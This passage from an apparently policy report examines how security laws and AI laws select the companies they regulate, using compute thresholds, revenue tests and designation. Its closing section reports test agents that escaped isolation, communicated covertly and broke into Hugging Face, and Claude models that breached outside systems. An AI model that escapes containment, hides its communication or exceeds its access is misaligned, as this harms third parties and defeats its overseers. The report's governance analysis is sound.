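| **UK critical suppliers** | Sector regulators | Significant impact on the economy or daily life | Bill not yet law | None |

Both financial regimes took about three years to designate their first companies. The UK rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody for another eighteen months, because they bind only designated companies, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains.

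Authorities spent some of that time on work they won't have to repeat, such as writing rules and building registers. The Treasury's second round came only four months after its first. Automatic rules can also be delayed, as NIS2 was by two years in France.

Designation by an authority involves a delay that automatic rules avoid, because the authority must first notice that a company has become important. CER requires states to review their lists at least every four years. That interval is reasonable for waterworks, but AI services can become important faster. ChatGPT was two weeks old when the EU adopted the directive in December 2022, and a list drawn up that month and not updated until the next required review would have omitted it throughout its rise.

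How quickly an authority notices that a supplier has become critical depends on the information it has. DORA's supervisors have unusually good information because every financial firm has to list its technology suppliers, so they can count how many firms depend on each one. British regulators would have to work this out from inspections, information requests and the supply chain assessments that operators will have to share.

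Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, welcomed a test based on impact instead of size but doubted that regulators could always trace which services depend on a supplier. Power stations, railways and water companies often use identical control equipment from a handful of manufacturers. They buy it through distributors, so even the manufacturer may not know where its devices are. One flaw could affect several sectors at once, and each regulator would see only the effect on its own sector.

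Individual designation works best when the candidates are few and conspicuous, as the large cloud companies were. It is much harder to use for small, obscure operators, although they are the main reason for having it. Government research in 2023 found about 11,000 managed service providers in the UK. Narayan said that the bill's size threshold covers 11% of them by number but 97.6% of their revenue. That is a good result for a simple rule, but it leaves almost 10,000 small firms, and regulators would have to find the few whose failure would cause serious harm.

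Regulators could start looking for critical suppliers by asking hospitals and power companies, which usually know which suppliers they can't do without. Witnesses from NHS Scotland told the committee that they often discuss critical suppliers with the authorities. Regulators would still miss suppliers further down the chain that the hospitals and power companies don't know about.

Spencer also predicted that companies would stop supplying hospitals and other regulated operators for fear of designation. Experience in finance so far suggests otherwise. Google Cloud and the data company LSEG welcomed their EU designation, and no company quoted in The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) objected. Form3, which is far smaller than the cloud companies, also welcomed its British designation.

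But all these companies earn a lot from finance, and designation may reassure their customers. The British financial regulators forbid designated companies from presenting their status as an endorsement, presumably because some would otherwise do so. A twelve-person software firm with one hospital among its fifty customers has much less to gain, and might well drop the hospital to avoid designation.

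Discretion also gives companies a reason to lobby, and the authorities consult candidates before they decide. The Treasury announced its first four names without explaining how each met the test, and the EU supervisors published an alphabetical list with no scores. These omissions are not evidence of favouritism, but they would make it hard for a competitor or a member of parliament to detect. DORA's 10% benchmarks help somewhat, because a supervisor who wanted to avoid designating a very large provider would have to justify disregarding them to colleagues in two other authorities and 27 countries.

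Numerical tests have not stopped companies from going to court over their status. Zalando's case against the Commission was about how to count users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued in November 2023 after the Commission designated it under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that combines numerical thresholds with individual decisions. ByteDance met the thresholds but argued that it lacked the market power they were supposed to indicate. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the designation and, in July 2024, ruled against the company.

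Courts usually leave authorities some room for judgement, so a company may find it harder to overturn an assessment of its importance than a counting error. Smaller authorities could still be reluctant to name a company that can afford years of litigation. If they named only suppliers that couldn't afford to appeal, the list would be worse even if they never lost a case.

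## Training-compute and revenue thresholds in AI laws

DORA's supervisors choose technology companies by counting the banks and insurers that rely on them. A frontier AI developer can endanger others before it has any customers if its newest model is stolen or misused. The EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. All three laws use training compute to identify them, and the two state laws also use revenue.

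### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody has settled how to measure this, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (European Commission, *Article 51*).

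In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, so officials may learn of a model months before it exists. If the estimate is below, the developer must keep a running total, because later training can take the model over the threshold. Classification under NIS2 changes much more slowly, because a growing company moves to a new class only after two accounting years.

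When a developer notifies the European Commission, it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, its argument should include actual or forecast benchmark scores and could also include details such as the model's size and training data. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that is still there.

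The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a moving standard. A company that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could argue that the leading models are now far ahead of its own, and might well succeed. This limits over-inclusion, but officials have to decide each case, and a small developer may find it cheaper to accept the duties than to contest them.

### Designation below the threshold

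The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
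- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Most of the list concerns the model's size or capability. The two user counts are closer to the dependence tests in NIS2 and DORA. A model that took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train could qualify through its reach if 12,000 European companies used it. But the annex has no criterion for whether those companies could switch to another model, which is a central question under DORA. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

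Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This excludes a weather model however much compute it used, which avoids some pointless regulation. But it also leaves a gap, because a model that designs only genetic sequences would probably be excluded too, even though it might help someone make a pathogen and Annex XIII explicitly mentions biological sequences.

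### The duty to protect the model

Companies in the systemic-risk class must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must also adequately secure the model, and the hardware and sites it depends on, against cyber attacks. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The British data centre rules do not clearly provide this protection.

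The duty falls on the company that places the model on the market under its own name. A company that only rents out chips or hosts the finished model has no duties under these articles. A developer that trains in a rented building must therefore get much of the physical protection by contract.

A model that a developer uses only internally may also fall outside the rules. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes and runs experiments for its own developer would not obviously meet either condition, even if it were the most capable in the world.

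These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

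### How to estimate training compute

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, it also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more. Training compute (C) is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of training tokens (D):

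**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

Meta trained its largest 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

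The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of theirs. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Applying the formula to those 37 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

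| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilisation, as in the earlier conversion from megawatts. The guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, a point President Biden's cluster rule left open. They accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25.

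The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are public. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and for failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned from them.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training on another five trillion tokens. A company that removed the model's safeguards with a few thousand examples would use a tiny fraction of that. The guidelines do not bind courts, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out, but the Commission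 will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU figure, so Llama 3.1 405B would not be covered. Officials can't designate a model below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it has no procedure for arguing that the model is harmless.

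Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a new model, publish basic information about it. Only a large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how it protects unreleased weights.

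The compute test identifies developers of powerful models, and the revenue test identifies which of them can afford the heavier duties. Revenue also roughly tracks how many people use a developer's products, but it is a poor guide to what a thief could steal. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing would escape the heavier duties even if it had the world's best model. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would face them, because the whole group's revenue counts.

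The test also lags behind fast growth. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100 chips cost about $140 million, so the two thresholds were initially similar. But computing gets cheaper, so a training run large enough to exceed both in 2025 might soon have exceeded only the first.

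In 2026 the legislature replaced that definition with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large frontier developers to file an ownership statement and pay for the office that supervises them. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. The act exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research.

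New York and California both require a large developer to explain how it secures its unreleased weights and to follow its own plan. But New York counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition is the same. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would therefore not have to report the theft if no one had been hurt.

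These laws don't cover compute providers either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies are not frontier developers if they only host, license or use other people's models.

The federal government may yet override both states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump issued an executive order that tells the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asks for a national law to replace them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as arriving during this dispute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and in the summer of 2026 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026)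 still gave 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date. A federal statute could remove both states' thresholds, even if it set none of its own.

### More models cross the threshold each year

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of such models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals for 2028.

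| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |

When applied to earlier years, the method produced intervals that contained the actual counts. It used a database from the research group Epoch AI, which had counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Later counts depend more on guesswork, because the leading American developers rarely publish the size of their models or of their training data.

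The forecast counts models, so it does not directly give the number of companies that would be regulated. One developer can own a dozen of the models, and some of the others will never be on sale in Europe. But Epoch's database includes only notable models, so it may miss some.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training compute used to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around a number this stable. But a model would fall below the threshold whenever a competitor trained a much larger one, even though it would be just as able to help with a cyber attack. Developers also keep the size of their largest training runs secret, so a company might not know where the threshold was.

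The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the training-compute threshold when technological changes make that necessary. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The text in force at the end of July still set the threshold at 10^25.

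### The same ability for less compute

Larger budgets take more models over the threshold, but better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023 would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2026, far below any of these thresholds.

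The price of using models has fallen even faster. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These figures show how quickly an ability that only a few companies could once afford becomes cheap for everyone. They don't directly show how much training compute a model needs, because the cost of running models also reflects better chips and price competition.

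Over time, a fixed training-compute threshold covers more ordinary models and misses more small models that match the previous year's best. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would exempt many of the ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of these capable small ones.

Distillation makes this harder to control. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's ability. The Commission's guidelines do not count the compute that trained the parent. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter student trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which the parent wrote two trillion:

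- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- writing the two trillion tokens: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- total for the student: 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's training compute is a third of the EU threshold, although the student could not exist without a parent model trained with five times the threshold. Adding the parent's compute to the student's would catch such students, but it would also catch thousands of small, narrow ones. New York's original bill addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act has no such clause.

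In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. All three laws count this compute, but a small amount of it can greatly improve a model. If the 70-billion-parameter model made 64 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating the attempts and learning from them would take about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 6% of the compute used in its original training.

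In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best models on the market, on mathematics and programming tests. But training R1 took well under 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the EU could have put it in the systemic-risk class only by judging its capabilities.

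A model can also do better if it works longer on each question. When the 70-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, the answer takes 1.4 × 10^17 operations instead of 1.4 × 10^14. Its training compute and the legal thresholds stay the same. The model's capabilities then depend partly on how many chips its user can afford, which gives compute providers a larger role than these laws reflect.

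### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. They argue that it correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders can check it. It also spares most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. But they would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, and would then base the precautions on tests of what those models can do. The EU partly follows this design, since a developer can rebut the presumption, while California and New York rely on the numerical thresholds alone.

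Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. She also objects that governments picked their thresholds without showing that risk rises at those points. She would prefer thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

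Heim and Koessler's argument is strong on over-inclusion, because a harmless model that meets the threshold can be exempted after closer inspection. It is much weaker on under-inclusion, because nobody inspects a model that falls below the threshold. R1 is a better example of this problem than Falcon, because R1 came close to the best models of its day.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better methods also help the companies with the most compute, so those companies should usually reach a dangerous ability first. If regulators learn about it from the largest models, they have some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. DeepSeek's R1 fits this pattern, but it arrived only four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, which is much less time than the EU takes to amend a threshold.

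### Regulating the company by its research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, selecting them, for example, by how much they spend on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves across all its work, including its security and its use of unreleased models, whereas a model threshold applies to one product at a time.

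A spending test would cover the laboratory with $5 billion and no revenue. It would also include spending on failed experiments and on training parent models, which the EU's count can leave out. A company could not get below the limit by splitting its work among several smaller models. Accountants already know how to audit research budgets, though a law would have to say which spending counts as AI research. Under a loose definition, a carmaker developing self-driving software might have to follow rules about biological weapons.

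The test would miss anyone who obtained a powerful model cheaply, as a company might by distilling a competitor's model or by downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. This is a serious gap for misuse. It matters less for theft, since the companies with the biggest research budgets probably also have the weights most worth stealing.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested measuring the model itself. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

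Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so lower is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options.

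The proposal concerns when developers should hold back, but a legislator could also use its measure, perplexity, as a threshold for deciding whom a law should bind. Perplexity measures what training achieved, so it would reflect better training methods, which the FLOP count ignores. A regulator would have to test every model on the same secret text and correct for differences in how models divide words into tokens. Unlike training compute, perplexity is also hard to know for certain before training ends, although developers can forecast it from smaller runs.

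Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into a computer network without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would not restrict such gains, so a developer close to the limit would have good reason to pursue them.

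## Whether security laws reach frontier AI developers

The AI Act and the two state laws bind a company because of the model it trains. NIS2 and the UK bill bind a company only if it runs a type of business they list, and neither lists training AI models. They therefore cover a developer only if something else it does is listed.

Suppose a developer has 900 staff and €2 billion a year in sales. It runs a chatbot with web search and sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' programs send questions and receive answers. It also sells agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A subsidiary in Dublin serves its EU customers, and the parent company in California serves its British customers. The parent keeps its strongest model for its own research.

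### A model as a cloud service

Security laws are most likely to reach frontier AI developers through their APIs. A customer can go from ten requests a day to ten million without speaking to anyone, and the requests arrive over the internet. The developer shifts chips between customers as demand changes. Thousands of customers share those chips, and software keeps their requests separate. NIS2's preamble counts software as a computing resource, so the API seems to have all five elements of a cloud service.

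The developer could argue that its customers don't have access to a "pool of computing resources" because they receive only text and can't choose the chips, store files on them or run their own programs. But users of online accounting software don't control the servers either, and the preamble clearly includes that kind of software. The argument is stronger for the consumer chatbot, whose users administer nothing. It fails if customers can train their own versions of a model or run agents on the developer's machines.

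The preamble doesn't mention AI models, and the British definition is no clearer. SCL warned that the cloud class could take in every application, and the same breadth would bring in an AI developer. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services. According to the explanatory statement in UK Parliament's August list, the amendment probes whether the definition already includes generative models and agents. Peers use probing amendments to make a minister explain a text, so the two evidently thought the wording was unclear.

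Classifying a developer as a cloud company affects what it must report if its model is stolen. A cloud company with 900 staff is an essential entity under NIS2, and the Commission's October 2024 regulation on digital providers makes an incident reportable if it can lead to the loss of the company's trade secrets. Model weights would normally qualify as trade secrets, so the developer would have to report their theft even if its API never went down.

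The UK moved in the same direction in the summer of 2026. The bill had required digital providers, when deciding whether to report an attack, to consider whether it compromised data relating to users of a service. The cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, proposed deleting the words "users of", so that providers would have to consider any data relating to the service. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) describes this as a broader test for reporting. The weights of a model that customers use through an API are surely data relating to that service.

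### ChatGPT as a search engine

A chatbot that looks up web pages to answer a question starts to resemble a search engine, because the definition of a search engine in EU law allows results "in any format". A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training doesn't search anything.

The EU first faced this question under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months to September. The second figure is far above the Act's threshold of 45 million, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate the service.

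The main difficulty is deciding how much of ChatGPT to treat as a search engine. People use the same text box to look up train times and to write a wedding speech, and ChatGPT searches the web automatically for some requests but not others. The Digital Services Act also covers only "intermediary" services, which carry or store other people's information, so OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that writes its own answers. The definition NIS2 borrows does not require a service to be an intermediary, so ChatGPT's search feature fits NIS2 more easily than the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission was assessing it.

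Designation under the Digital Services Act would not require a developer to protect its model weights, because that Act is not about cybersecurity. Under the AI Act's preamble, a company that manages the risks of a model built into a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Theft of the weights would be one such risk.

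NIS2 lists search engines in Annex II, so a developer whose only listed business is a search engine would be an important entity, however large it was. The UK also lists search engines, and being based in California would not exempt a developer that serves British users.

### Agents, research and suppliers

A developer's agent may do the work of a managed service provider if a customer lets it log in to the customer's servers and apply updates. On the ordinary reading of the law, the customer is still managing its own systems and the agent is a tool, like a remote-control program. The developer would be managing those systems if it signed a contract to run the customer's IT and used agents, with some human staff, to do the work.

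An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones would have made this distinction clearer in the UK. It would have excluded companies that only develop, license or support software, provided they have no continuing "privileged" access to the customer's systems, meaning the power to change settings, install software or exercise administrative control. Many AI agents have that power, but the amendment doesn't specify whether an agent's access counts as its developer's. This question would matter more as customers hand more of this work to agents.

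NIS2 also covers research organisations (Annex II), which it defines as entities whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to exploiting the results commercially. A laboratory that trains models and plans to sell them later fits this definition well. A charity that publishes everything and sells nothing falls outside it, as do universities unless a member state includes them. The 900-person developer is a borderline case because it spends most of its money on research but now also runs a large business. The UK regulations and the bill have no research sector.

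The remaining way security laws can reach a developer is through its customers. NIS2 requires a covered hospital or power company to consider the security of its direct suppliers, so such a customer may ask an AI developer for audits and prompt warnings of breaches. These are contract terms, which a developer with many other customers can refuse.

In the UK, a regulator could also designate the developer as a critical supplier. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download), both the model and its developer could fall within the bill. The statutory test is narrower, because the regulator would have to show that an incident in the developer's systems could disrupt what the developer supplies, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life. That condition might be met if a hospital sends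 every scan to a model the developer hosts, but not if a power company runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, because that copy would keep working even if the developer's whole network went down.

Regulators can therefore designate the developer of an important model only if somebody covered by the rules depends on its continuing supply. Lord Ravensdale wanted to stop regulators from designating a supplier solely because it served a single essential operator or public authority. That would exclude a developer whose model only one hospital trust relied on.

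| Possible entry | NIS2 | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models sold through an API | Probably a cloud service, so essential if large | Probably a cloud service |
| Chatbot with web search | Search engine for at least the search feature, so important | Search engine for at least the search feature |
| Agents that run customers' IT | Managed service provider if the developer itself does the managing | The same, if it has access to the customer's systems |
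| Commercial AI research | Research organisation if research is the primary goal, so important | No such class |
| Supply to a hospital or power company | Contract terms only | Covered if a regulator designates the developer |

Both regimes therefore probably cover the 900-person developer, but as a cloud company or a search company. The developer makes the first assessment of whether it is covered. If its lawyers decide that an API is not a cloud service, it will not register, and a regulator will have to notice and challenge that decision.

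### Forty staff and billions in the bank

An independent laboratory with 40 staff, no revenue and €5 billion in assets would still count as a small enterprise, like the solar park with five staff. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a roughly similar company. By April 2025, it had reportedly raised about $3 billion with around 20 employees and no product.

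In the EU, the laboratory is probably a research organisation, which is a type of entity the law covers, but it is too small to meet the size test. Most of the grounds on which a member state can waive that test require a service whose disruption would cause harm, and this laboratory provides no service. A state might instead use the ground for entities that are critical because of their "specific importance" to a sector at national or regional level. A government could argue that this describes the country's leading AI laboratory, though it would have to treat research as a sector in which one organisation can be critical.

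Ownership can change this result. If a cloud company with 100,000 staff buys 30% of the laboratory, 30,000 of them count towards the laboratory's headcount, which would make it a large enterprise and, as an Annex II business, an important entity. If venture capital funds buy the same 30% and none of them controls the laboratory, it stays small, even though its weights are just as valuable.

The gap usually closes once the laboratory starts selling something. With €5 billion in assets, it becomes medium-sized after two years of turnover above €10 million. But a thief or a hostile government may want the model weights well before then. AI agents also make it easier to stay below 50 staff, because the formula counts only people. A laboratory with 40 researchers and thousands of agents still has 40 staff.

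The UK bill exempts small digital providers too. When an MP pointed out that some technology firms do a great deal with few employees, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that size "is not a complete or perfect proxy". According to Hansard, he cited the power to designate critical suppliers, as he had for small data centres. That power doesn't cover a laboratory without customers, because it isn't a supplier to anyone.

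Kidron proposed an override for the British size test. It would apply if the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, decided that a company's service posed a risk to public safety or national security "disproportionate to the size of the person". Her explanatory statement refers to services that would cause harm if disrupted, but the amendment's wording is broader and could include a service that is dangerous because people misuse it. The override could therefore cover a 40-person company that sold access to a model with exceptional hacking ability. A laboratory that sold nothing would still not be covered, because the override applies only to companies that provide a digital service.

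If the laboratory owned a cluster of at least 10 megawatts in the UK, the data centre rules would apply, but they would mainly protect the building's own systems.

### The model that stays in-house

The 900-person developer keeps its strongest model for internal research, so no customer depends on it. The EU and the UK treat such a model differently.

NIS2 requires covered companies to protect the systems they use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". If one company both sells the API and runs the research cluster, the cluster is part of its operations, so its security duties extend to the unreleased model. But in the example, the Dublin subsidiary is the EU provider, and the cluster belongs to its parent in California. The subsidiary must manage risks to the parent's servers that it uses to answer customers, but it does not use the research cluster. The parent could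 therefore argue that NIS2 does not cover the cluster.

The British duty is narrower. A digital provider must manage risks to the systems it relies on to provide its service in the UK, and it doesn't rely on a model it hasn't released. A regulator might still be concerned about the cluster that holds the model if an intruder could use it to reach the machines that serve customers. The developer could address that by separating the two networks, which would protect its customers but leave the stronger model outside the law. Baroness Lloyd's wider reporting test doesn't clearly cover the unreleased model either, because its weights are not obviously data relating to a service.

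The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee regards this as a gap in British law more generally. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published on 18 November, says that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The report's list of ten gaps includes weak controls on how developers train, contain and internally use models before release. It also points out that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

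### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. They came from a group of around 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other. According to Mondaq, the agents reportedly found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing.

Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents. ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude models had breached other organisations' systems. These incidents make it hard to attribute the July intrusion to one company's carelessness.

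Security law covers the victim of such an incident fairly well. Hugging Face hosts models and programs for its users, so it is probably a cloud provider, and a covered provider would have to report a break-in to its production database. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to report, because NIS2 ties the reporting duty to an incident's impact on the company's own services, and OpenAI's services kept running. A regulator might argue that agents which escape a test environment have compromised the developer's systems too, and that the directive requires companies to limit the effect of incidents "on other services". That argument stretches rules written with outside attackers in mind.

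The laws would also have to cover tests. If OpenAI had run the agents in a research subsidiary with no customers, the subsidiary would have had no British digital service to protect.

### Emergency shutdown powers

British politicians had been trying to add AI to the cyber bill since February. In committee, the shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed that operators reporting an incident should also say whether it involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system. His proposal, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), also covered failures whose effects the operator had limited or prevented. It put no duty on AI developers and was not added to the bill.

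The Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed new clause 12 went much further. It would have given the technology secretary an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it.

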